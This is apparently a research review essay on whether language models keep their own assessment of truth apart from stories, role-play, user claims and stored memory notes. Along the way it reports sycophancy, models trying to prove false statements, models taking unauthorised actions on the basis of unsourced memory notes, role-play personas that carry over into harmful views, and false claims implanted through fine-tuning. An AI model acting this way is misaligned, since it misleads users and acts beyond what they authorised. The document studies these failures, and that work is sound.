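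There are other signs that the assistant role is unusual. *The Assistant Axis* gives examples in which Gemma 2 27B, told to act as a judge, responded as "Judge LawBot", an AI emulating a judge. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, its response included "I am Judgement" instead. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Marks's team report a more systematic test. A user says they will set a dice problem if a coin lands heads and ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails, and the text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. The assistant's preferences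 had apparently affected what the model wrote for another speaker. If the assistant's factual assessments did the same, they would look much more like the model's own than like one character's opinions.

The assistant's answers are also fairly stable. Even after the chakras conversation, Gemma got nearly all the general factual questions right. The radical view can explain this too, since post-training makes the assistant the most likely speaker in almost every context. But a character that is almost always the speaker may be enough for the model to have its "own assessment".

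### Playing a role and realising it

An actor who plays a doctor and a student who trains as one both learn to do what doctors do. If someone in the audience collapses, the actor calls for help, and the student who has become a doctor provides it. The actor plays the role, whereas the doctor realises it, meaning that she is what the role describes.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to apply this distinction without first deciding whether models have minds. He defines a system as having a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that such states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

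The actor playing a doctor doesn't quasi-believe that he can treat patients, because his behaviour as a whole suggests otherwise. But a model that answers as the assistant in nearly every conversation, and returns to those answers after a story, does quasi-believe what the assistant says. In this limited sense, it realises the role. *Fictionalism about Personas* discusses the stronger claim that a model has a character's actual mental states, and objects that this claim can't explain how training would produce those states. The objection doesn't apply to quasi-beliefs, because they don't require mental states.

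Congdon objects that a single prompt to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, so we should speak of predictions instead. But a villain's lines in a role-play that the user requested are poor evidence of what the model quasi-believes, just as an actor's lines are poor evidence of what the actor believes. The objection would be serious if the prompt changed all the behaviour we use to interpret the model. Sturgeon and colleagues tested character training that made models defend far more of a character's mistakes, and this training may move a model from playing a character towards realising it.

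Chalmers also proposes that what has the quasi-beliefs is a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. He rejects the weights because they do nothing until a computer runs them, and any particular machine because one conversation can move between several. The fresh conversation about the sun and the one with the story are therefore different threads, even though they use the same weights. A leakage rate compares two groups of threads, much as a drug trial compares two groups of patients.

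This makes "the model's own assessment" ambiguous when a long conversation changes the assistant's answers. If the thread about chakras keeps claiming that the assistant is a god, that thread quasi-believes it. The claim still differs from the model's usual assessment, but "usual" here means what the same weights produce in most other conversations.

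## Whether models represent truth in a context apart from their own assessment

While a model writes the story about life in the sun, some claims are true in the story and false of the real sun, while others are true of both. There are four combinations:

| Claim | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Beings live inside the sun | True | False |
| The sun is extremely hot | True | True |
| Nothing lives inside the sun | False | True |
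| The sun is a frozen rock | False | False |

If a model keeps its own assessment of what is true while writing fiction, it should have two signals, one for what is true in the story and one for what is true in reality. If a conversation changes what the model represents as true, as it seemed to when Gemma discussed chakras, the signal for reality should move closer to the signal for the story. On the most radical view, the two signals could still exist but would represent what the narrator and the assistant hold true, and neither would be the model's own assessment.

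Most truth probes can't show whether a model represents truth in a context separately from its own assessment, because researchers train them on statements without any context, so none of the statements are true in a story but false in reality.

### Following the text or judging the premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's output for one claim changes when related claims come before it. One example is a school science question about whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The text first labels the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" correct, then answers the question. A model could take the premise as true because the text labels it correct, which would be premise adoption, or it could ignore that label and rely on its own assessment of where New York is.

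To tell these apart, the researchers changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the premise. They compared the probe's probability for the answer on its own, p(h), with its probability after the affirmed premise, p(h; q+), and after the denied premise, p(h; q−). The premise effect is the change that the affirmed premise makes:

PE = p(h; q+) − p(h)

Two error scores then measure opposite failings:

E3 = max((p(h; q−) − p(h)) / PE, 0)

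E4 = |p(h; q−) − p(h; q+)| / PE

E3 penalises a model for not following the text. If the text denies a premise that supports the answer, the answer shouldn't become more likely than it was with no premise. E4 penalises a model for not relying on its own assessment. A model that does rely on it should react the same way whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

Suppose the model holds the premise true, and the probe gives the answer a probability of 0.50 when it appears alone and 0.80 when it follows the affirmed premise. The premise effect is 0.30, and the scores depend on the probability the probe gives the answer when it follows the denied premise.

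| Probability after the denial | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.67 | The model follows the text |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A mixture |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | The model follows its own assessment |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Neither, since denying the premise helps more than affirming it |

On the science questions, probes on Meta's Llama 2 7B mostly followed the text. One probe gave answers that the premises supported an average probability of 0.50 without the premises, 0.78 after the text affirmed them and 0.59 after the text denied them. Its E3 was 0.21 and its E4 was 1.36. This looks like premise adoption, because the premises were school-level facts that were probably in the model's training data.

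The researchers also used captions of pictures that the model couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by claims such as "The children are wet." The model therefore had no way to assess whether the captions were correct. One probe scored claims that fitted the caption at 0.90 when the caption was described as correct and 0.81 when it was described as incorrect. Its E4 was only 0.28, which should indicate that the model relied on its own assessment of the caption. More likely, the probe responded to the words about children and water and was little affected by the word "incorrect". A low E4 is therefore poor evidence that a model has an assessment of its own.

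The probes also reacted to text that should have made no difference. When Schouten's team replaced the premises with random letters, the outputs of probes trained without premises often shifted about as much as they had with the real ones. Unrelated facts had a similar effect. Training the probes on examples with premises reduced these errors to roughly half to three-quarters of the effect of real premises, but switching to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't consistently reduce them. This is another reason to compare a story with an equally long text on a different subject.

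Wherever a probe did better than guessing, its output depended on the premises, so no layer seemed to contain an assessment independent of the context. The researchers also compared two versions of another small model, OLMo 7B. In the later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was influenced more by the text than the version without that training. Post-training may therefore make a model more likely to represent what it has just read as true.

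Finally, the researchers pushed the model's activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" and then read the probe at the answer. The probe's probability of truth fell by at most about 10 percentage points for answers that the premises supported, and rose for answers that they contradicted. The model's truth signal for one claim therefore helps to set its signal for the next. But the experiment measured only probe scores, so it doesn't show that the signal changes what the model writes. The models are also old and small by late-2026 standards.

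### Two perspectives on one story

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for two assessments of the same claim. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on Mistral 7B to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

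Many of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, represented what was really in the pitcher. Far fewer represented Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy, and some heads represented both. The representation of Noor's belief is the sort of "believed by person X" signal that Levinstein and Herrmann had warned about, and it resembles the marked claims in Leslie's theory of pretence.

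The signals affected the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards "she believes it, but it is false", Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%. Random pushes had no effect. Accuracy on characters who were not mistaken fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. On another small model, DeepSeek 7B, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, so the push mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. GPT-4, a larger model, already answered 98% of the questions about mistaken characters correctly without a push.

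This is good evidence that a model can represent one claim from two perspectives at once. But Noor's pitcher is fictional, so "what was really in the pitcher" means what was in it according to the story. Both signals belong in the "in the story" column of the table, so the study doesn't show that a model keeps truth in a story apart from truth in the world.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

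An older experiment did set a model's output against real facts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Some questions asked what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. The correct answer to such a question depends on what Bob thinks, even if he is wrong about the city. The researchers trained eight small models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

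The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes usually still picked out the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the researchers also trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. But a new probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels could still read the correct answer from the last layer almost as well as from Alice's prompts. In these layers, a probe trained in one context could not be relied on to find that answer in another, so a reversed probe score is compatible with a model that still represents the truth in some other direction.

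The main limitation is that the researchers had trained the models to give correct answers for Alice and wrong ones for Bob. Training on both tasks favors keeping the correct answer available. A request for a story involves no such training, so the result may not apply there.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word from the model's activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out.

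*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the later work most relevant to this question. The researchers had models judge whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed the instructions, for example by asking whether it was incorrect. A simple probe trained on the ordinary question scored an AUROC of 0.815 on that question but only 0.650 on the reversed one. The researchers then compared the activations for the same answer under different instructions and found that they differed mainly along typically about eight directions. With those directions removed, the same probe scored 0.802 on the reversed question.

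As in the quirky models, the judgement was readable in earlier layers and the disruption came in later ones. When the reversed question led a model to contradict its earlier verdict, the cleaned-up probe still matched that verdict. The pattern held in models of up to 32 billion weights. Some of what looks like a change in a model's assessment may therefore be a change in how it has to express that assessment, which could partly explain what happened on opposite day.

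Applying the same method to a story would be risky. Jang and colleagues could treat the differences between instructions as irrelevant because the right judgement was the same under all of them. If the sun story had really changed the model's assessment, that change would be among the differences, and removing them could hide it.

### Facts about fictional worlds

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel, but Frodo never existed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent such claims in the same way as other truths. It used true and false statements of five kinds: empirical, logical, definitional, ethical and fictional. The false fictional statements were mistakes about the fiction, such as "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark."

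On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind of claim worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained only on facts about the real world could tell correct claims about novels and films from incorrect ones. To find what the kinds didn't share, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe, deleted its direction and trained another on what remained. After they had removed the shared directions, some directions still separated true from false for fiction but were nearly useless for anything else. The model therefore seems to represent truth in fiction with both a signal shared with other kinds of claim and a smaller one specific to fiction.

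These results don't show that models confuse novels with reality. The researchers presented each claim as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so there was no story for the model to keep separate. They also compared correct claims about fiction with incorrect ones, which doesn't test whether the model distinguishes what is true in a story from what is true in reality. A probe that detected what people commonly write would give the same result. A harder test would include claims such as "There is a school for wizards in Scotland", which is true in *Harry Potter* but false in reality.

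A frame made a large difference when the researchers used one. They placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and counted the true statements as lies, because those broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored around 0.55, so they tracked neither. Von Klinski and colleagues later trained a probe that usually tracked the truth under such instructions, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in the earlier probes.

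Ying and colleagues also studied content asserted by users. They asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user with a PhD had endorsed a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers compared the replies where it switched with ones where the user had endorsed the answer the model already favoured. The model agreed with the user in both sets, but had abandoned its own answer only in the first. Probes trained on facts could barely distinguish the two sets, while a probe trained on pairs of these replies distinguished them almost perfectly.

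This is one of the best candidates for a signal of premise adoption, because it separates going along with a user from agreeing with them. But the researchers didn't test whether it makes the model go along with users. They pushed Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the direction shared by all kinds lowered them by about 7%. The direction for going along with users lowered them even more. These effects are small, and none of the test questions included a user's opinion.

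### Claims about things that don't exist

A two-way probe must classify every statement as true or false, which is a problem for fiction because many of its claims are neither. For example, if Captain Mira commands the eastern city in the sun story, there is no fact outside the story about who commands it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even when the researchers added a way for the probes to abstain. The researchers' own probe, which had a third option, did much better. It also worked better on subjects it hadn't seen in training.

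The same study found that the directions for "true" and "false" were far enough from opposite that they had to be measuring partly different things. A story could therefore weaken the signal that a claim is false without strengthening the signal that it is true, and a single truth score would not separate these two effects.

However, the third signal isn't for fiction, because the researchers chose names that appear neither in the world nor in any story, to imitate things a model has never learnt about. Their probe may simply detect unfamiliar words. They also found that their "true" direction affected the models' output, but they didn't report testing this for "neither".

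In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added claims from real works of fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home. They gave 21 models a list of 100 claims about fictional or invented things, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. For statements the median model accepted without the list, the table shows how often it stopped calling them true when given the list.

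| Claims in the list | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, two versions | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
| Fiction, correct and incorrect claims | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, correct claims only | 17% | 29% |

Familiar fiction did less damage than invented names, perhaps because the models recognised it as fiction. This would fit the finding that human readers absorb fewer errors from stories with dragons and witches, though the models were given only a bare list.

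The models became less willing to accept that Surat is in India, but they didn't start to believe that Bikini Bottom is real, so these figures don't measure leakage in the usual sense. A model that has just read 100 claims about unfamiliar places might reasonably become cautious about the next one, and the researchers counted "neither" as a withdrawal. The list also had no frame to show that it was fiction.

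By contrast, the probes in the same study reclassified fewer than 8% of true statements as not true. In this half of the experiment, the models never read the list. The researchers retrained the probe with the fictional or invented claims labelled as true and left the activations unchanged. The low figure shows that the boundary between true and untrue statements is hard to shift by relabelling examples. The experiment didn't test whether a story would change the activations, so it can't show that the models kept their own assessment and changed only their answers.

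### What would count as a separate signal

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from contextual truthfulness, which can include fictional information. There is evidence that models represent contextual truthfulness. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained linear probes to detect text that its source doesn't support. A probe on Gemma 2 9B came close to a perfect score of 1 on news summaries, but scored 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions. A claim can fit its source and also be true, so we also need a signal of the model's own assessment of the claim.

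To show that a model represents truth in a story apart from its own assessment, researchers would need to measure both on the same text, using all four kinds of claim in the table about the sun. They would also need to avoid claims that are merely far-fetched, because models' representations of probable, improbable and impossible events reflect human judgements of plausibility, according to *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025). A slightly wrong figure for the sun's diameter would make a better test than a claim that the sun contains a civilisation. Stating the test claims word for word in the story would also help, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes become less reliable when a model has to work out an answer in several steps.

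Changing the signal for the story should change what the model writes next in the story but not its later sincere answers, and changing the signal for reality should do the reverse.

The closest finding to a causal signal is a direction that controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from its own knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to use the statement or to ignore it. After some training, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 gave the right answer under both instructions for 85% to 95% of the examples. The researchers then copied activations from one version of a prompt into the other to find where in the model the instruction took effect.

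In each model they found a single direction in one layer that worked like a knob. Turning it one way made the model answer "England", and turning it the other way, "France". They had found the direction in specially trained models, but it also worked in ordinary ones, including models with only pre-training, and on prompts with no instruction about which source to use. This mechanism, like the truth signal that Ravfogel and colleagues found in tiny models, can't be specific to the assistant character.

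This is strong evidence that something inside a model causes premise adoption. But the knob selects the source of the answer, not whether the model represents the claim as true. A model could answer "England" while still representing "Paris is in England" as false, or the statement could have changed that representation too. We couldn't tell which from the knob's position. Minder and colleagues also used bare statements instead of stories.

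As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have found separate signals for truth in a story and truth in the world and shown that each controls its own kind of answer. With existing tools, a researcher could have a model write the sun story, turn the knob towards the context and check whether a good truth probe still scores "beings live inside the sun" as false. If the probe did so while the model answered "yes", the model would be answering from the story without changing its own assessment.

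## Whether pretended and asserted content reaches later answers

The three views of models predict different behaviour after a story or role-play ends. If role-play leaves a model's own assessment in place, its sincere answers should return to normal as soon as the user ends the role-play. If a conversation can change what a model represents as true, some of that change could last as long as the conversation stays in the context. If a model has no assessment outside a role, its later answers depend on whether ending the story brings back the usual assistant. These predictions concern behaviour, so researchers can test them on commercial models whose activations they can't read.

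### Debates, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some trials, which used moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, a second model spent ten rounds trying to change the first model's position, either in open debate or with a set technique such as appealing to values. In others, the model read a long political text or researched a political topic on the web, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty.

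The researchers also tested models' actions. In one test, a model acting as a border official had to use software tools to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents, and another model judged which policy the decision favoured. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position or action changed.

| Model | Stated position after debate | Action after debate | Stated position after reading | Action after reading |
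|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in stated positions tend to carry over into actions, but the results for web research make this doubtful. After research, Grok 4 changed its stated position in only 10.8% of cases, far less often than after reading, yet it changed its actions in 24.7%, about as often as after reading. The other models' actions also changed at similar rates after both activities, so much of the change may be ordinary variation between attempts. Stated positions seem to vary less between attempts. GPT-5 changed its position in only 1.7% of cases after research, so chance probably doesn't explain most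 of the 13.5% after reading.

Although Geng and colleagues write that each debater took a side, the models were defending their own views, not assigned ones. The researchers chose questions on which models already disagreed and prompted each model to argue that "your view is correct". A model that switched had therefore moved towards its opponent's view. The debates test the effect of content that another speaker asserts, not of pretended content.

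It is also unclear how much of this is leakage. The researchers wanted dilemmas with several plausible options and no obviously correct answer, so a model that changes its mind after ten rounds of argument may be behaving sensibly. But with each of the five techniques its opponent used, GPT-5 switched in 61% to 73% of cases. Facts and data worked best, but appeals to the views of respected leaders worked 64% of the time, even though a leader's endorsement is a weak reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma.

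For the reading task, the researchers tried to separate the effect of a text's arguments from that of its general slant by removing the sentences most closely related to each survey question and retesting Grok 4 on ten questions. Conservative texts changed its position about 90% of the time when complete, and 83% to 90% of the time with up to 200 sentences removed. Geng's team infer that a text's overall framing matters more than what it says about the topic. That would be leakage, since a book's tone on other subjects is no evidence about gun control. But a conservative book also contains general arguments about government that bear on many of the questions, and those stayed in the text. When Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, its position still changed 77% of the time, so the specific arguments apparently mattered too.

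### After the story or role has ended

Factual questions with known answers avoid this difficulty, but researchers have rarely asked them after a story or role has explicitly ended. Lampinen and colleagues asked about the sun right after the story text, without first saying that the story was over, and found that the truth signal barely changed. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have asked a model the same factual questions during a story or role, after an explicit exit, and in a fresh conversation, so we don't know how much an explicit exit helps.

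*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) has a suitable design, although it concerns users' claims. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers choose a wrong answer in advance. They ask the question in a clean conversation, then after a user has argued for the wrong answer with growing insistence, and then after a step meant to undo the user's influence. With a story in place of the insistent user, the same three measurements would give

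share removed by the exit = (inside − after exit) / (inside − fresh)

where each term is the share of answers that follow the story's claim. Suppose a model says that something could live in the sun in 90% of its answers inside the story, 14% after the exit and 2% in fresh conversations. The exit removes 76 of the 88 points, or about 86% of the effect, and the remaining 12 points are the leakage rate.

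An experimenter could also check whether leakage fades over the conversation. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) does this for false claims that appear to be the model's own. The researchers secretly replace the model's fourth reply with a false statement, then track its answers over ten later turns.

There is some evidence that roles can return after they seem to have ended. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that lost the system-level instructions supporting its persona, "Paul", while the earlier conversation stayed in its context. After an ordinary greeting, it spoke of Paul as someone else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord, a chat service. When the user replied that they were reading its messages there, it went back to speaking as Paul.

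Deleting the role-play itself may not be enough either. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, researchers collected models' yes/no answers to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. Models became more likely to give unsafe advice in a new context when it included answers they had given after dangerous advice. The answers were unrelated to safety, but they evidently carried information about the character who had given them. This finding concerns conduct, though, and doesn't extend to factual answers.

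### Roles that nobody announces

A user can only end a role-play that they know about. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Benji Berczi's team showed that models also take on roles that nobody has named. They filled the context with biographical facts, a method that Sturgeon and colleagues later borrowed. The facts were about Adolf Hitler, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border," and none expressed a political opinion. The team then asked the model who it was, along with questions about unrelated matters.

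Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler at around six facts and nearly always did so by fifteen. GPT-4.1 levelled off at doing so about 90% of the time. The models' answers to unrelated questions also changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means fully in line with human values, Llama's answers fell to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts, while GPT-4.1's fell only to between 70 and 80. In a follow-up with nine characters and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models took between three and ten facts to adopt a character half the time. Models that adopted harmless characters expressed almost no harmful views.

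The facts have to identify a character the model already knows well. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and old-fashioned bird names in the model's context had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Training a model on such bird names did change it, so the same kind of material can affect a model through training without affecting it through context.

Berczi's team also found that models can limit such a role to marked questions. They put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace." Llama then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time and stayed closer to the usual assistant on untagged ones. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the pattern. This simple form of quarantine needed no training, but the context included examples of how to answer untagged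 questions, which a user asking for a story doesn't normally provide.

A related result suggests that how a pretence is ended may matter. Researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when it saw a tag. With the tag, it did so 60% of the time. Adding ordinary AI answers with the same tag reduced this to zero, whereas adding them without the tag raised it to 72%. The model apparently learned from the untagged answers only how to behave when there was no tag. If stories work in the same way, a correction that doesn't mention the story might not change how the model treats the story's claims.

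A reader who tried similar prompts found that Llama's answers sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together somebody's profile. Berczi's team replied that they had seen this too, and that taking on a character from facts in the context is "largely role-play". This fits the view that playing a role doesn't change the model's own assessment, but it also means that a model can be role-playing when the user thinks its answers are sincere.

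### Claims that users state or suppose

With user-asserted content there is no frame to close, and the model has to judge the claim on its merits. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of presenting a false claim to small open models. A user might say "The capital of France is London", "Suppose London is the capital of France" or "My brother believes the capital of France is London." The researchers then asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted a model as following the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and they used only facts that the model got right when it had not read the claim. Their measure was

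context-following rate = answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers that follow prior knowledge)

On average across 16 models, suppositions, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance. Hedged claims and reports of other people's beliefs ranked significantly lower than chance. Plain statements did not differ significantly from chance.

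This doesn't mean that suppositions affect models' sincere answers more than assertions do, because the question came straight after the supposition. Somebody who says "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is Paris the capital of France?" may well want the answer "no", whereas the same answer after a plain statement is a mistake. To find out whether supposed content affects later answers less than asserted content does, the researchers would have to end the supposition before asking the question.

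Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, but Qwen3 chat models of all sizes followed them often. None of the models had more than 30 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested larger models in *Ask Don't Tell*, though on debatable questions rather than facts. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 40 questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user made a claim, and rose further when the user said "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-5 was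 the least sycophantic of the three.

The model was less sycophantic when it first turned the user's claim into a question than when it was told not to be sycophantic. So some of its apparent agreement may be a response to how the message is phrased. A user who wants a model's own assessment of a claim should probably ask whether it is true without giving their own opinion.

A request can also take a false claim for granted. *It agrees because you pushed back* describes BrokenMath, an October 2025 benchmark by Petrov and colleagues that gave models false mathematical statements to prove. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but still tried to prove the false statement in 29% of cases. This kind of premise adoption is harmful because the user gets a bogus proof. The leading models have since become far better at mathematics, so the rate may well be lower now.

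### What assistants remember

Some assistants now keep notes about their users and add them to the context of later conversations, so pretended content can outlast the conversation it came from. If a user role-plays a pregnant detective and the assistant writes down "User is pregnant," that note could change the assistant's advice about a headache months later.

Users would often have no reason to notice that ChatGPT had stored a note about them. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed 12,112 stored notes from 766 people and found signs that the user had asked for the note in only 0.6% of them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that a summary page lets users view and correct what ChatGPT has stored, but they have to open it first. Garimella didn't count notes that came from role-play, and there seems to be no published figure for how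 common they are.

There is better evidence on a similar error. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether models that write such notes keep track of who said what. In one version of a conversation, the user says they live in Seattle. In the other, a third party says so and the user never confirms it. A model can write the note "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, although only the first justifies it.

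The researchers tested seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, with seven models on 350 pairs of conversations. On average, the models recorded 17.8% of the unconfirmed claims as more authoritative than they were. The average was 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates look modest mainly because the models recorded only 26.0% of the unconfirmed claims at all. They misrepresented the standing of about two-thirds of the claims they recorded.

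In Leslie's terms, the notes have lost their quotation marks, but a simple instruction prevents much of this. When Zhan's team required the models to keep the claim in question, the models misrepresented 55.8% of the unconfirmed claims. Telling them to also record who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed cut this to 9.9%, with almost no loss of information. A similar instruction to record that a claim came from a story would probably help with role-play.

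Such notes also affect what models do. When Zhan's team gave models notes with no record of their source, the models took actions the user hadn't authorised in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test that ran from conversation to action, automatically labelling each note with its source reduced the rate from 16.9% to zero. With the labels, the models completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without them.

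### Mistaking real content for pretence, and correcting instead of reporting

Models can also mistake true reports for fiction. A model's training stops at some date, so a true report of a surprising later event may look like the premise of a story or a trick question in a test. If the model treats the event as invented, it keeps true information out of its sincere answers. No study seems to have measured how often current models do this. A model that dismissed everything it read would pass every test of leakage, so a fair test would include true reports from after the model's training alongside equally surprising false ones.

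In a different reverse error, a model corrects a false belief when the user only wants it to report that belief. Mirac Suzgun's team tested 24 models for this in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In a typical prompt, the user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", where p is some claim. The correct answer is yes whether or not p is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for true claims and 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models were 95% accurate when the false belief was somebody else's, but only 62.6% accurate when it was the user's.

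The difference suggests that the models can represent a false belief as somebody's belief, but tend to switch to checking facts when the belief is the user's. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including some from 2026. The models correctly answered about 25% of questions about false beliefs when their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, and about 76% when it didn't.

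Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. For verbs such as "believe", "think" and "suppose", the models' accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 80.7% with an instruction not to check facts, and 37.2% with an instruction to check them. The models were therefore mostly capable of the task but answered a different question. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the belief. It was 50 points lower on false claims than on true ones for "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher for "I seriously doubt".

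This is roughly the opposite of premise adoption, because the model gives its own assessment instead of accurately recording what the user thinks. For example, an assistant taking notes for a doctor needs to record that a patient believes a treatment is working, even if it isn't. But Nguyen and Salim warn that telling the model not to fact-check could also suppress corrections that users need.

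## What happens when false content is trained into a model

A false claim trained into a model's weights can affect every conversation, usually with nothing to mark it as pretended or supposed. The story about life in the sun affects the model only while it is in the context.

The three views of models differ on how much this matters. If role-play leaves a model's own assessment in place, it should be easy to get the model to drop claims made in the context, and only training should change its assessment. If a conversation can change what a model represents as true, the effects of a claim in the context and a claim trained into the weights should differ only in degree. If a model has no assessment outside a role, what matters is whether training attributes the claim to the assistant or to another character.

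### Three ways to implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, one at a time, by three methods:

1. Prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
2. Direct editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed the weights where the model seemed to store the fact, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake.
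3. Synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, from a world in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They compared the methods by belief depth, which has three parts. The first is generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For example, a model that accepts the claim about cakes should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, meaning whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents real knowledge.

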